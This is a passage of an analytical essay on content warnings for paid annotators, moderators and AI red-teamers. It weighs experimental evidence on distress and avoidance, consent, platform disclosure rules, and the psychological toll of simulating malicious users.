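Of the 355 students in Kimble and colleagues' study, including 36 assigned the neutral passage, 58 (16.3%) didn't complete the PTSD questionnaire two weeks later. These students hadn't started with more PTSD symptoms than the rest and were no more likely to have experienced assault. But the dropout rate is weak evidence of whether anyone wanted to stop reading, because most had only to answer an emailed survey, which a student can ignore for many reasons.

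Of the about 1,880 people who signed up for Sanson and Garry's experiments, 16 quit straight after a warning. This result is more informative than Kimble and colleagues' because nobody had told the participants to expect unpleasant material, so people who dislike it had no reason to stay away. Kimble and colleagues mentioned assault in the consent form, and some students who wanted to avoid the subject may never have signed up.

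These low rates among volunteers are a poor guide to whether paid staff are willing to carry on. A participant agrees to a few minutes or an hour of mild material and knows that it will end. Takarangi and colleagues paid people $2.50 for the Instagram task, which didn't require them to uncover anything. An annotator usually can't judge an image without seeing it, and may lose income by declining it.

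Kimble and colleagues expect avoidance to be even rarer in real courses than in their study, because students would have to ask an instructor for permission or accept a lower grade. By the same reasoning, if reviewers have to ask a supervisor before skipping an item, few will do it, and many who badly want to won't ask. Kimble and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded only who switched passages, not who would have liked to. An employer who sees that staff rarely skip anything likewise doesn't know how many wanted to, and shouldn't conclude that they are comfortable with the material.

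Paid staff might also want to avoid material more than volunteers do. In the diary study, people saw about four warnings in a week, and when they chose to look, it was usually out of curiosity. A moderator who has watched hundreds of violent videos probably has little curiosity about the next one.

### Whether looking away helps

If warnings barely change how often people look at disturbing material, they offer little protection through avoidance, but they also can't be teaching many people to avoid things. Kimble and colleagues make this point about the fear that warned students will stop doing their coursework. Supporters and critics of warnings have argued for years about whether avoidance is good for people, and both sides tend to assume that warnings cause a lot of it.

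The critics' concern comes from the treatment of PTSD. Someone who was attacked in a car park may feel relieved each time they avoid one. The relief makes them more likely to keep avoiding car parks, so they never learn that most are safe. The meta-analysis team wrote for Heterodox Academy that avoiding reminders of trauma makes PTSD worse and that treatment encourages patients to confront those reminders.

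Supporters of warnings value the choice they give people. The Mental Elf's reviewers, who work on suicide prevention, report that many young people want warnings before content about self-harm and suicide. They also cite others who argue that warnings give people a sense of agency. Someone can decide not to read about suicide on a bad evening without meaning to avoid the subject permanently.

The critics' argument is sound for everyday reminders of a person's own trauma, but it doesn't show that reviewers benefit from watching everything in the queue. Takarangi and colleagues point out that exposure therapy requires prolonged exposure and a therapist's guidance, and that scrolling past distressing images provides neither. A moderator who watches a video of a stranger's murder for 20 seconds and then opens the next file isn't getting exposure therapy either.

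However, there is little direct evidence that looking away protects people. In the mock Instagram feed, people who uncovered a larger share of the images became slightly more anxious (a correlation of 0.14, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.26). Those who uncovered every image didn't differ significantly from the rest. Very few people in the study avoided the negative images completely.

Leaving an image covered doesn't remove the anxiety the warning causes either. In a second study, Takarangi and colleagues showed people 20 warning screens and never revealed the images. Their anxiety rose by 0.39 standard deviations, while the anxiety of people who saw plain grey screens hardly changed (0.02). Annotators who skip every flagged item might therefore still become anxious from seeing the warnings.

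Kimble and colleagues' follow-up suggests that a single mild passage does little lasting harm, even to people who might seem vulnerable. On a scale from 0 to 10, average distress was between 5.1 and 5.6 right after the reading, whether or not students had been through an assault. Two days later it was below 3. PTSD symptoms didn't increase over two weeks, even among students who had probable PTSD at the start, though that analysis included only 24 of them. People had little to gain by looking away from material like this. Looking away could help much more for someone who reviews graphic violence every day, since daily exposure was associated with more distress in the moderator surveys.

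Bridgland suggests watching for extremes, because people who often need to avoid online material, or who binge on it until they become distressed, may have an underlying problem that warrants therapy. A reviewer who asks not to review child abuse material but continues to review everything else fits neither description.

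## Warnings as consent to paid review work

A content warning may be worth giving even if it doesn't reduce a worker's distress, because people should know what they are agreeing to. Surgeons tell patients about the risks of an operation for the same reason, although this doesn't make the operation safer. Someone who agrees to label the tone of ordinary chats hasn't agreed to read messages from people considering suicide. A task designer who includes such messages without warning has wronged that worker, even if the messages don't upset them.

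The experiments on distress and avoidance are weak evidence against this argument. Most volunteers view flagged material anyway, but people can want information that wouldn't change their decision. Columbia Journalism Review's *Black in Moderation* (2023) draws on interviews with six Black Americans who had worked in trust and safety, the departments that write and enforce platforms' rules. One of them would still have taken the job after a fuller warning, but felt they should have been able to "consent to a larger degree". If a study counted only refusals, a better warning would appear to have no benefit for this person.

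The anxiety that warnings cause is a drawback. A few minutes of unease seems acceptable when it helps a worker make an informed decision about a job or a long batch of work. The same unease is harder to justify before each of 200 images if the worker has already made that decision and can't skip any of them. The consent argument therefore supports job-level and task-level warnings more strongly than item-level ones.

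Another objection is that consent means little when people need the money. Poverty does limit what a warning can justify, since a worker's signature doesn't make dangerous hours or a lack of support acceptable. But withholding warnings wouldn't give poor workers any more freedom, and it would take away an informed choice between two badly paid tasks, one of which they might find much easier to bear.

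### What makes the choice real

A warning gives workers a real choice only if it is specific, it arrives before they commit to the work, and they can refuse without losing pay or damaging their rating. Many warnings are too vague. All six people in the Columbia Journalism Review interviews had heard that they would probably see sensitive content, but most didn't know how extreme it would be or how often they would see it. One had heard only that some of it would be "gnarly".

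A platform executive who took part in a study by Qian and colleagues suggested telling workers the odds, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain kind of harmful content. This would be much more informative than "may contain sensitive material", but the number should describe the whole task. If each item independently has a 1 in 100 chance of being harmful, a worker who reviews 200 items has an 87% chance of seeing at least one harmful item (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A worker who read "1 in 100" as the risk for the whole batch would badly underestimate it.

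The timing of a warning matters because refusing gets harder as people commit more to the work. A crowdworker who declines a task after reading a warning on its listing loses a few seconds. A moderator who reads the same warning after moving to another country may not be able to afford to refuse. Some people also learn their limits only after exceeding them. One crowdworker in the same study had to view a violent fight before realising that they never wanted another task in which someone got hurt. Workers therefore need to be able to change their minds after they have consented.

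Workers are usually paid only for completed tasks, which makes it hard to leave partway through. Suppose a task pays $6 for 30 minutes and the first disturbing item appears after 20. A worker who leaves then gets nothing, while one who stays gets the full $6 for ten more minutes, or $36 an hour. The pressure to continue is strongest near the end, when the worker knows most about what the task involves.

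### How task designers judge the risk

Task designers make most of the decisions about what to disclose. For *Locating Risk*, Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 of them, 16 from industry and 7 from universities, and asked each to talk through a real task containing sensitive content. All but one worked in the United States.

The task designers relied largely on intuition, without direct input from workers. One assumed that regular internet users were already used to harmful content. Another reviewed the material with colleagues to agree on how much harm was acceptable, and a third considered whether the share of negative items was high enough to need a warning. These methods could lead to opposite decisions about the same task.

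The designers also disagreed about what a warning is. One data analyst thought an accurate task description was enough and didn't regard it as a warning. Another designer put "toxicity" and "minority groups" in the keyword field. Some used general phrases about sensitive or controversial material, while one told workers that the task might cause fear and depression. For consent, what workers learn about the task matters more than whether it is called a warning. They would learn more from the task title "Label messages sent to a suicide hotline" than from a formal warning that some content may be sensitive.

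Task designers can learn from workers' feedback, but it may come mainly from people who coped. One designer said the platform's feedback form appeared only at the end of a task, so anyone who left early never saw it. Another got around this by adapting a survey tool to show a form to people who tried to leave. A third had stopped collecting feedback because they believed workers exaggerated their complaints. But another designer realised how serious the harm could be when a worker wrote that the content had given him PTSD.

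Few employers checked any of this. One company's quality assurance department reviewed every part of a task before launch, but a designer at another company said nobody would face consequences for ignoring its disclosure guidelines. All the academics said their ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules for research on people. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that designers who care about ethics may have been more willing to be interviewed, so ordinary practice could be worse.

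### Fears about recruitment and data quality

Some task designers worried that warnings and filters would leave them with too few workers or slow down their projects. Others thought honesty would help recruitment, because workers discuss task designers on forums and return to those they trust. Neither group had tested its belief. Designers could easily test this by posting the same task with different descriptions, assigned at random, and comparing how many people accept it, finish it and do it well.

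The experiments with volunteers suggest that a warning might put off only a few people, though crowdworkers who can choose other tasks could be more selective. If an accurate description did drive many people away, the task designer would have a practical problem, and it would also mean that those people had been doing work they would have refused if they had known what it involved.

Data quality is a more serious concern, because a warning can change who takes part. Suppose 40 of 100 potential annotators would label a joke as hateful, and half of those 40 decline the task after reading a warning about hate speech. If everyone else stays, only 20 of the remaining 80 would label it hateful, so the rate falls from 40% to 25%. An AI model trained on those labels would learn a more permissive standard. One designer chose not to use a platform's sensitivity filter because the task needed people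 who would react to the material.

But a task designer can reduce this bias without keeping people uninformed. They could recruit more people from the groups most likely to object, tell them what the task involves, and pay them enough to make it worthwhile. This might cost more or take longer, and some bias could remain. Withholding warnings avoids these problems by exposing the most sensitive people to material they haven't agreed to see.

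Designers also worried that warnings would influence people's answers. One designer, whose tasks asked workers to annotate bias to help develop AI tools for job postings, told Qian and colleagues that revealing too much about the subject could bias the results. This concern is reasonable in a study of spontaneous reactions but less convincing for much annotation work, where the instructions already tell people to look for hate speech or violence.

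Disclosure may improve the data. One designer noticed more short, vague answers when workers hadn't had an adequate warning, and suspected that they were paying less attention because the questions upset them. This is one person's observation, and poor instructions could have had the same effect. Qian and colleagues call the choice between disclosure and data quality "a false binary". This seems right for many labelling tasks but too strong as a general rule, because a warning can change who takes part even if it improves the answers of those who stay.

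### What workers and platforms wanted

For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian and colleagues held individual one-hour design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and 3 platform representatives, so that workers could speak freely about those who control their pay. Participants described their own experiences, proposed ideas and then criticised mock-ups of warnings, filters and other tools. The sessions show what people want and where they disagree, but nobody used the tools on real tasks.

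Workers generally wanted specific warnings. One wanted to know what the images in a task contained before deciding whether they could work on them. Another had abandoned a task because its content was too "brutal". But some workers cared more about whether a task was fun or paid well, and one said that many others would take anything for the money.

Opinions differed more about filters, which hide certain tasks from workers who don't want them. Three workers preferred to read a warning and decide each time, partly because a filter might leave them with less work. Another wanted filters for particular categories. One worker said they would accept fewer tasks to protect their mental health. Several task designers feared that filters would reduce participation, and one pointed out that a broad "sensitive" filter could hide tasks a worker would have been happy to do.

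Workers disagreed about how strictly platforms should have to honor their content filters. One said that anyone who had refused sensitive content should never see it again. Another thought occasional exposure was almost unavoidable but wanted strict enforcement for racist content, which had harmed them personally. A platform representative said that asking workers about their preferences at sign-up gives the company "some cover". Reliably filtering out the content they refuse is harder, because it requires large collections of accurately labelled tasks.

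Task designers understood the word "sensitive" differently. One thought it referred to workers' private information, another to topics that upset people with certain experiences, and a third to the kind of content that carries a warning on Netflix. One designer rarely read the platform's definition because they felt they already knew what it covered. A worker who sees only the word "sensitive" has little idea what the task designer meant.

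Software could help task designers write better warnings. One mock-up of an AI tool displayed a message that 90% of similar tasks carried a warning about explicit or disturbing content, and suggested keywords such as "hate speech". One designer said they would probably follow a norm that strong. Others wanted to edit the text or choose between several suggestions, and one would trust the tool only if it included an explanation of how it identified similar tasks.

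A tool that copies common practice would also copy its omissions. If most designers of red-teaming tasks failed to mention sexual violence, the tool would suggest leaving it out. Another mock-up based its suggestions on what workers had reported finding disturbing, which seems a better starting point, though it would still need reports from people who had quit.

Workers and task designers disagreed about oversight too. One worker wanted platforms to review warnings, and another thought task designers should be responsible for any problems their warnings caused. But one designer disliked the idea of an AI system scanning or judging their work, even if it did so accurately. Qian and colleagues suggest that designers who feel unfairly policed might move to another platform, which would give platforms a commercial reason to keep enforcement weak.

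Workers and task designers also disagreed about pay. One worker reported earning about $12.50 an hour, and several thought $30 to $50 would be appropriate. One task designer worried that higher pay would attract people sensitive to the content. Another suggested paying more without advertising it, so that people would decide based on the warning. That might reduce the temptation, but workers also need to know the pay when choosing a task.

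The platform executive who proposed giving odds also suggested letting workers choose between answering a harmful question and doing five extra harmless ones for the same pay. Workers who refused the harmful question would work longer but lose no income. This would work only if the platform had enough harmless questions to offer, and one worker said that sensitive tasks were becoming hard to avoid.

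### What the platforms require

Prolific now requires task designers to add a warning whenever a study includes sensitive content, and to choose between "sensitive topics" and "exposure to explicit or disturbing content". The warning appears on the page people see before they accept a study. Prolific expects keywords that name the content, a broader warning in the study description, and the fullest account in the consent form. It gives "Moral and immoral behavior, emotional video clips" as an example of keywords that are too vague.

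Task designers should also use a filter that limits the study to people who have said they are willing to see harmful, graphic or upsetting content. Prolific acknowledges that the filter isn't enough for sexually explicit material, because the filter question doesn't mention it and people may not have considered it when they answered.

The rules also address some designers' concern about influencing workers' responses. Researchers may conceal a study's purpose if participants have agreed to deception in general and learn the truth afterwards, but they can't conceal the type of content participants will see. A task designer could therefore avoid saying that a study measures racial bias but would have to say that it contains racist language.

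Generative AI makes accurate warnings harder to write because nobody can fully control what a model will produce. Prolific tells task designers to label these tasks by type and severity, for example as mild, moderate or extreme, and to let people skip any task without penalty. This comes close to meeting all three conditions for a real choice, but how well it works depends on whether task designers comply. The keyword box is technically optional. Prolific may pause a study if it finds sensitive content without a warning, but some people may already have seen the content by then.

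Amazon Mechanical Turk had a cruder system. It required a fixed phrase in the title of any task that might contain adult content, such as nudity, and limited the task to workers with an "Adult Content Qualification". AWS's *Selecting eligible workers* describes these as people who had said they were over 18 and willing to work on "potentially offensive content". A worker might accept nudity but not racist abuse or footage of a killing, and a single qualification couldn't record that difference.

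Amazon has since closed Mechanical Turk, and task designers had until 30 October 2026 to approve or reject the last completed work, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* reports that many workers had already moved to competing platforms, and that Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific all recruit people to train models. Prolific's published rules aren't a reliable guide to the rest of the industry. Qian and colleagues found little public information about how commercial annotation services such as DataAnnotation, Remotasks and SurgeAI disclose risks.

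### The cost of stopping

According to Prolific's *Sensitive or disturbing study content*, participants who reserve a place and then become concerned about the warning can cancel without harming their account. Prolific says they can also leave partway through without affecting their score or their access to later studies, but they won't be paid.

Partial payment is possible but uncertain. Prolific's *Can I make partial payments to participants?* tells researchers that they should pay for time already spent in certain circumstances, such as when a technical error on their side stops someone from finishing. But Prolific tells participants who have a technical problem that they can ask the researcher to consider a partial payment, and that researchers aren't obliged to make one. An upsetting image is a less clear-cut reason for leaving than a broken web page, so a distressed worker has even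 less assurance of being paid.

*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports that workers on Mechanical Turk worried a lot about their approval rates, because many task designers accepted only people with very high ones. They were also frustrated when task designers rejected their work without explanation, which left them unpaid. A worker who handed in an unfinished task to recover some of the money would therefore have risked getting no pay and a lower approval rate.

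Crowdworkers who took part in the design sessions had felt this pressure. One found part of a task so sensitive that it caused them stress, but felt they had "no option than to complete it". Several thought people who leave because of the content should receive at least part of the payment. One didn't mind losing the money if a task badly affected their mental health, but thought there should be no other penalty.

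*To Pay or Not to Pay* (Benbunan-Fich, 2023) examines the ethics of paying people who consent to an online study, start it and then choose to quit. The case against paying them is most persuasive if the study was described accurately and the unfinished data are useless. It is much less persuasive if the person left because of something the description omitted.

Annotation also differs from many studies because partly finished work is often useful. If an annotator labels 60 of 100 comments before stopping, those 60 labels are still usable. One designer in the sessions said they would still want to use data from people who left, and considered partial payment reasonable. Paying for each completed label would remove most of the pressure in the $6 example, because workers who left would lose only the pay for labels they hadn't completed. Some people might accept tasks and do only the easy items,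 but designers could limit this by randomizing the order.

### Job advertisements and signed forms

For people in regular jobs, the job posting is the employer's first chance to warn them. A 2024 analysis of more than 300 trust-and-safety job postings found warnings in only 14, less than 5%. Most of those 14 listed the warning under responsibilities or qualifications rather than as a notice about working conditions. An OpenAI posting for a product policy manager was one of the better examples because it mentioned erotic and violent material and explained why the job might involve it. The postings without a warning weren't necessarily all misleading, since some trust-and-safety jobs may involve little contact with disturbing content.

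Some employers ask workers to sign a warning after they have started the job. The form that Accenture sent to YouTube moderators named PTSD, which made it more specific about the danger than most of the warnings that task designers described to Qian and colleagues. But these moderators were already in the job, so refusing the risk meant giving up their income.

A consent form that warns workers about disturbing material can also give the employer a record that they knew the risk. The information can still be true, and workers may be glad to have it. But an employer who mainly wants protection from complaints has no reason to make refusal easy. A useful test is whether the employer also offers workers practical options, such as a transfer to other duties, time to decide, or pay for those who decline.

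Legal claims may encourage companies to warn people earlier. In January 2025, contractors sued Scale AI, which supplies human-labelled data to AI developers, alleging that disturbing material had harmed them psychologically and that they had been misled about the work. A company worried about such claims could describe its tasks more honestly. It could also add a broad paragraph about "potentially disturbing content" to every contract, which would tell workers almost nothing about their specific task.

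### Whether a warning shows that someone cares

Some supporters value warnings as a sign of respect, whatever their effect on distress. *Sending Signals* (Pratt, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 738 US undergraduates recruited through Prolific. Each student watched two short videos of instructors lecturing on PTSD. Before the lecture, the instructor gave a trigger warning about sexual violence, said the classroom was a "safe space", did both, or made a neutral remark. Students then rated the instructor and imagined being in the class.

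| Students' rating | Size of trigger warning's effect (d) | Size of safe-space message's effect (d) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instructor is trustworthy | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Instructor cares about students | 0.13 (inconclusive) | 0.41 |
| Class feels safe for speaking up | 0.00 | 0.23 |

The safe-space message improved all three ratings. Pratt and colleagues conclude that trigger warnings had no overall impact. Their evidence for this is good on trust and on feeling safe to speak up, but weaker on whether the instructor cared, the rating closest to the claim they were testing. For caring, a model with an effect fitted the data better than a model without one by about 2.3 to 1, below the 3 to 1 they required in either direction. A warning may therefore make someone seem slightly more caring, but much less so than the safe-space message did.

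The words "safe space" may explain little of the difference between the two messages. The safe-space message also told students to "feel free to disengage as necessary" if the material became too distressing, whereas the trigger warning only described what was coming and how some people might react. Students may have responded to the permission to stop, the concern for their emotional safety, or the label. Comparing trigger warnings with and without permission to stop would help separate these explanations.

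Combining the messages didn't produce the best results, as the safe-space message did less to make the instructor seem caring when it followed a trigger warning. Pratt and colleagues suggest that students who felt the warning didn't apply to them may have stopped listening. The study didn't test the opposite order, which might work better. The safe-space message also made instructors seem more left-wing and more supportive of censorship. A task designer could probably avoid this by leaving out the phrase "safe space" and explaining how to stop.

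The students were judging a stranger in a video that lasted a few minutes, whereas annotators can compare what a task designer promises with what happens when someone leaves. If annotators are told "stop whenever you like" and are paid for the work they have already done, they may feel the trust that the students reported. But the same promise could persuade people to start a task they can't afford to stop if leaving means losing all their pay.

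## Repeated exposure and the red-teamer's active role

Most people in the warning experiments saw between one and about 20 items, in a session of about an hour at most. Content moderators often have to judge an item within 10 to 30 seconds, according to Spence and DeMarco, and sometimes make thousands of these decisions in a shift. The table compares a typical experiment with paid review and shows how each difference probably affects a warning's usefulness.

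| | Typical experiment | Paid review | Likely effect on a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 1 to about 20 | Hundreds or thousands a shift | More useful on single items, less useful as one notice at the start |
| Duration | Up to about an hour | Hours a day, often for months | Unpredictable |
| Pay | Small fee or course credit, whether or not people look | Income that depends on judging the items | Less useful |
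| Freedom to stop | Nearly complete | Often costs income | Less useful |
| Who controls the material | A researcher who has already seen it | The queue, or partly the worker in red-teaming | Less useful |
| Outcome measured | Mood and anxiety within minutes | Illness, sleep and resignations over months | Unpredictable |

The judgement about the number of items has some experimental support, because people waiting for shocks or pictures were calmer when a reliable signal came before each one. The other judgements are mostly inferences from how the work is organised.

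Duration is the largest difference. Of the 67 workers Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 61% reviewed or generated content for 30 to 40 hours a week, and 45% did so for more than four hours a day without a break. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), a guide for researchers, recommends annotating hate speech for no more than three hours a day. Even under that limit, an annotator could do 15 hours in the first week.

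Pay and the freedom to stop affect whether a worker can use a warning. Pausing for a minute before each of 90 flagged items takes an hour and a half, which is hard to fit around a quota. In *The People Behind the Screens*, UNI Global Union calls on technology companies to remove productivity targets for the worst material and set strict limits on exposure to it. Without such changes, workers may not have time to prepare after seeing a warning.

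Researchers can also describe their images exactly, because they chose them. A content moderator is often the first reviewer to see an item, so a warning about that item has to come from software or from the user who reported it.

### A flag on 1,000 items

An invented example shows how much depends on the share of disturbing items in a queue. Suppose a moderator reviews 1,000 items at 10 to 30 seconds each, which takes about three to eight hours. Software flags 90% of the disturbing items and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. One queue contains 5% disturbing items and another contains 80%.

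| | 5% disturbing | 80% disturbing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disturbing items | 50 | 800 |
| Disturbing and flagged | 50 × 0.9 = 45 | 800 × 0.9 = 720 |
| Disturbing but unflagged | 5 | 80 |
| Harmless items | 950 | 200 |
| Harmless but flagged | 950 × 0.05 = 47.5 | 200 × 0.05 = 10 |
| Harmless and unflagged | 902.5 | 190 |
| Chance that an unflagged item is disturbing | 5 ÷ 907.5 = 0.6% | 80 ÷ 270 = 30% |
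| Chance that a flag is right | 45 ÷ 92.5 = 49% | 720 ÷ 730 = 99% |

In the first queue, only about one unflagged item in 180 is disturbing, so the moderator has good reason to relax when there is no flag. A flag appears roughly once every 11 items, or every two to five minutes, and the moderator braces each time. But about half the flags are false alarms, since only 45 of the 92 or 93 flagged items are disturbing.

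In the second queue, the flags are almost always right but help much less, because only 270 items in the whole shift are unflagged and nearly a third of those are disturbing. If the software caught 99% of disturbing items, the chance that an unflagged item is disturbing would fall to 4% (8 ÷ 198), but the moderator would still spend most of the day looking at flagged material. An employer who tests flags on a mixed queue could therefore overestimate how much they would help a team that handles only graphic violence.

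A blanket warning that "some items may be disturbing" would be true of both queues, but the moderator still couldn't tell one item from the next. Each would carry a 5% risk in the first queue and an 80% risk in the second. Adding these percentages to the warning would help someone decide whether to take the work, but they still wouldn't know when they could relax.

Blanket warnings suit short, mild tasks better. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* describes one from a 2021 study on Mechanical Turk. The task description said that the study might make people feel targeted or remind them of bad experiences online. People could then decline without seeing any comments. Those who stayed rated a small number of comments, most of them only moderately toxic, so they had little need for a warning on each.

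The example also assumes that everyone agrees on what is disturbing. *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (2024), which examines warnings for individual passages of text, notes that triggers are subjective and that personalised flags would require detailed knowledge of each person's vulnerabilities. A moderator whose child has died may want material about dead children flagged without having to tell their employer why.

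Flags for graphic material could miss other content that harms people. *Perspectives on content severity among content moderation team members* covers 34 moderators and 166 support staff, such as team leaders and mental health workers. Most participants thought moderate content did more damage to moderators' well-being than graphic content. Support staff made up most of the sample, so this may not be the majority view among moderators. If the participants' view is right, software that catches 90% of gore could catch far less than 90% of harmful content.

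### Getting used to the material

Many reviewers say the shock fades. In *Content Moderator Startle Response*, Bharucha, Steiger and colleagues (2022) studied 78 moderators in the Philippines and Estonia who had been in the job for six months or less. They found that transparency, understanding and preparedness were the main factors in how strongly moderators were startled and how they got used to the material. These mattered during recruitment and training as well as on the job.

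This is some of the most direct support from moderators for telling people early what the job involves. But it comes from moderators' accounts of their own reactions, with no comparison group that knew less beforehand. Moderators who adapted easily may also remember their preparation as better than it was.

Police staff and others in law enforcement describe a similar change in *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*. They were distressed at first but gradually became desensitised, until only new kinds of material provoked a strong reaction. One investigator felt physically sick at the start but could later eat sandwiches while viewing the images. If moderators adapt in the same way, warnings would be most useful in the first weeks and when the material changes. An experienced moderator would learn more from "This video shows a method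 of torture you haven't reviewed before" than from "graphic violence". This is an inference, since the interviews didn't test warnings.

A weaker reaction doesn't necessarily mean less harm. Two of the law enforcement participants were uneasy about how little they now felt. One content worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened could cloud their judgement, and another felt both hardened and hypersensitive. Interviews with current staff also miss people who left without adapting. In Spence and DeMarco's company survey, moderators with daily exposure had the most distress, which would be surprising if getting used to the material usually protected people.

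People may also get used to the warnings. Most computer users have dismissed a cookie notice or a software pop-up without reading it, and an annotator could easily do the same with a warning that appears before every batch. Most warned people in Sanson and Garry's experiments remembered the warning, but they had seen only one, so the result is weak evidence about people who see hundreds.

There is a little evidence that the anxiety can persist through some repetition. After seeing 20 warning screens with no images behind them, Takarangi and colleagues' participants were still more anxious than they had been at the start. Twenty screens in one sitting is far fewer than a moderator might see in a week, though, and their anxiety may have been fading by the end. Workers might eventually ignore warnings, which would remove both the anxiety and any benefit. Worse, they might stop reading the warnings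 but still tense up whenever one appears.

Matching the wording of each warning to the item might keep people's attention, because each warning would give new information. Flags that are wrong half the time, as in the first queue, would probably make people pay less attention.

### Whether small effects add up

The pooled experiments can't rule out that a warning makes people very slightly more or less distressed after they see the material. Whether such an effect would matter over a year depends on how much of it lasts until the next day.

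Suppose warnings add 0.05 standard deviations of distress in each shift. If all of it disappears overnight, the worker is never more than 0.05 worse off. If half of the accumulated distress carries over to each new shift, the total approaches 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.10, which is still tiny. If 90% carries over, the total approaches 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.50 and reaches 0.45 after 22 shifts. A benefit of the same size would build up in the same way.

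Single-session experiments can't show which of these cases is realistic. Bridgland and Takarangi found slightly slower recovery after two weeks, but their finding concerned people's own bad memories. It is a reason to test whether effects accumulate in reviewers, not evidence that they do.

Anticipatory anxiety could add up more simply, as time spent feeling tense. If each flag in the first queue causes one minute of anxiety, the 92 flags in a shift cause about an hour and a half. In the second queue, flags appear on 73% of items, so the anxious periods would run together. But a worker who would otherwise be tense all day could still spend less time tense with the first queue's flags, because they leave several hours to relax.

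Studies of moderators over time are somewhat reassuring about the work as a whole. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 people at the outsourcing company TaskUs whose main job was to review highly graphic material. They were taking part in the company's resilience programme, and their scores on psychological questionnaires changed only slightly during the study.

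Everyone in that study had passed a psychological screening test before being hired, discussed the role in interviews and confirmed that they were willing to do it. The changes may therefore have been small because the staff were resilient, because recruitment was honest about the job, because the programme helped, or because of some combination of these. The study had no comparison group without these protections, so their effects can't be separated. The results do suggest that steady deterioration isn't inevitable, at least among selected and supported staff.

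### When the worker writes the prompt

Unlike annotators and moderators, red-teamers ask for the harmful material. Someone who prompts an image model for a beheading already knows the subject, so a "graphic violence" label adds little. They don't know exactly what the model will produce, but surprise may be only part of the problem, because they also have to think up the harmful material. Gillespie and colleagues quote a red-teamer who suggested "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work" as a motto for the job.

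Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that simulating a malicious person carries its own risks, because taking part in harm can hurt people in ways that watching it doesn't. They say one possible result is moral injury, which is guilt or shame after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs.

Part of the evidence Pendse and colleagues cite comes from US veterans. Those who had killed someone had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for their exposure to violence. Pendse and colleagues also cite trauma symptoms among slaughterhouse workers. These findings support the idea that what people do can matter as well as what they see. But these groups had killed people or animals, whereas a red-teamer who gets a model to write a threat hasn't threatened anyone and may prevent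 real threats later. The comparison suggests a way red-teaming could cause distress, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

Pendse and colleagues anticipate the objection that nobody gets hurt. In response, they mainly cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram's participants believed they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) asked 34 people to shock a computer-generated woman each time she answered a memory question wrongly. All of them knew that she and the shocks weren't real.

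Twenty-three participants could see and hear the woman, who protested as the shocks continued. Twelve of them wanted to stop, and six did so before the last shock. The group's average heart rate rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 near the end. When the woman stopped answering, participants waited a median of 23 seconds before saying "Incorrect", the signal for the next shock, and some repeated the question. This is good evidence that people can become stressed by harming a character they know is artificial.

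The other 11 participants received the woman's answers only as text, which is closer to most work with chatbots. They reacted much less. One wanted to stop, but all 11 gave every shock. Their average heart rate rose from 78 to 82 at the start and had fallen to 79 by the end. As Pendse and colleagues say, this group also showed some physical arousal, but the buzz of the shock machine may have contributed to it.

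The text format may not explain the weaker reaction, because the woman in that version never protested. Slater and colleagues say they don't know what would have happened if she had. A chatbot playing a victim can beg in detail, which might be more upsetting than the bare answers in this experiment. In much red-teaming, however, the model plays an accomplice that supplies the insult or the bomb recipe. The red-teamer only imagines the victim, so nobody asks them to stop.

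Pendse and colleagues also say that harming virtual characters can cause "extended states of distress", but Slater and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that. After about ten minutes of shocks, then five minutes of rest and an interview, the character returned to say "Nothing happened, I'm fine." The researchers designed the study so that any distress would pass. A critic quoted in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of such studies, called the experience "capable of traumatizing its subject despite its virtual nature", but this was an ethical objection rather than a finding about participants.

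### Guilt about acts that aren't real

Video games are a closer comparison in one respect, because players act out a role while knowing it is fiction. In *How Do Video Games Elicit Guilt in Players?* (Ahn, Grizzard and Lee, 2021), 101 students played the same seven-minute scene, in which a detective questions a murdered person's mother until she cries. Half had read that the detective was a serial killer in disguise, and the others that he was trying to catch the killer.

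Players felt more guilt when they saw the character as immoral and when they saw his actions as their own. But they were less likely to see a bad character's actions as their own, so playing a villain may increase guilt in one way and reduce it in another. The estimated effect of the backstory on guilt, through how moral the character seemed, wasn't statistically significant. Ahn and colleagues also didn't assign people to identify with the character, so players who were already prone to guilt may have been more likely to see his actions as their own.

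Some red-teamers seem to distance themselves from the prompts they use. One told Zhang and colleagues that a list of ready-made prompts was reassuring because "I didn't come up with this." This might also explain why others felt worse as they got better at the job, since a clever attack is harder to attribute to someone else.

A good purpose can also reduce guilt. *Testing Moral Disengagement and Proteus Effect Predictions on Feelings of Guilt* describes how players can come to accept virtual violence when they think it is justified. Red-teamers have an unusually strong justification because their attacks are meant to protect users. But soldiers may also believe in their cause, so a good reason doesn't guarantee protection.

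Guilt about virtual acts can last beyond the moment. In *Surviving at Any Cost* (Cristofari and Guitton, 2014), people who felt guilty after harming others in an online zombie game later changed how they behaved, often to make amends. A player's choices in this multiplayer game could make another person lose something, so it resembles real wrongdoing more than a private conversation with a model does.

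Pendse and colleagues compare red-teamers to actors, which is useful for understanding red-teamers who spend a long time in one persona. Actors who played patients for medical trainees developed some of the symptoms they were portraying, and others began to confuse a character's thoughts with their own. These cases don't show how common such effects are. Actors use their voices, bodies and emotions for hours, while many red-teamers type a few sentences and move on. But a red-teamer who studies white supremacists for a week to imitate them is closer to an actor.

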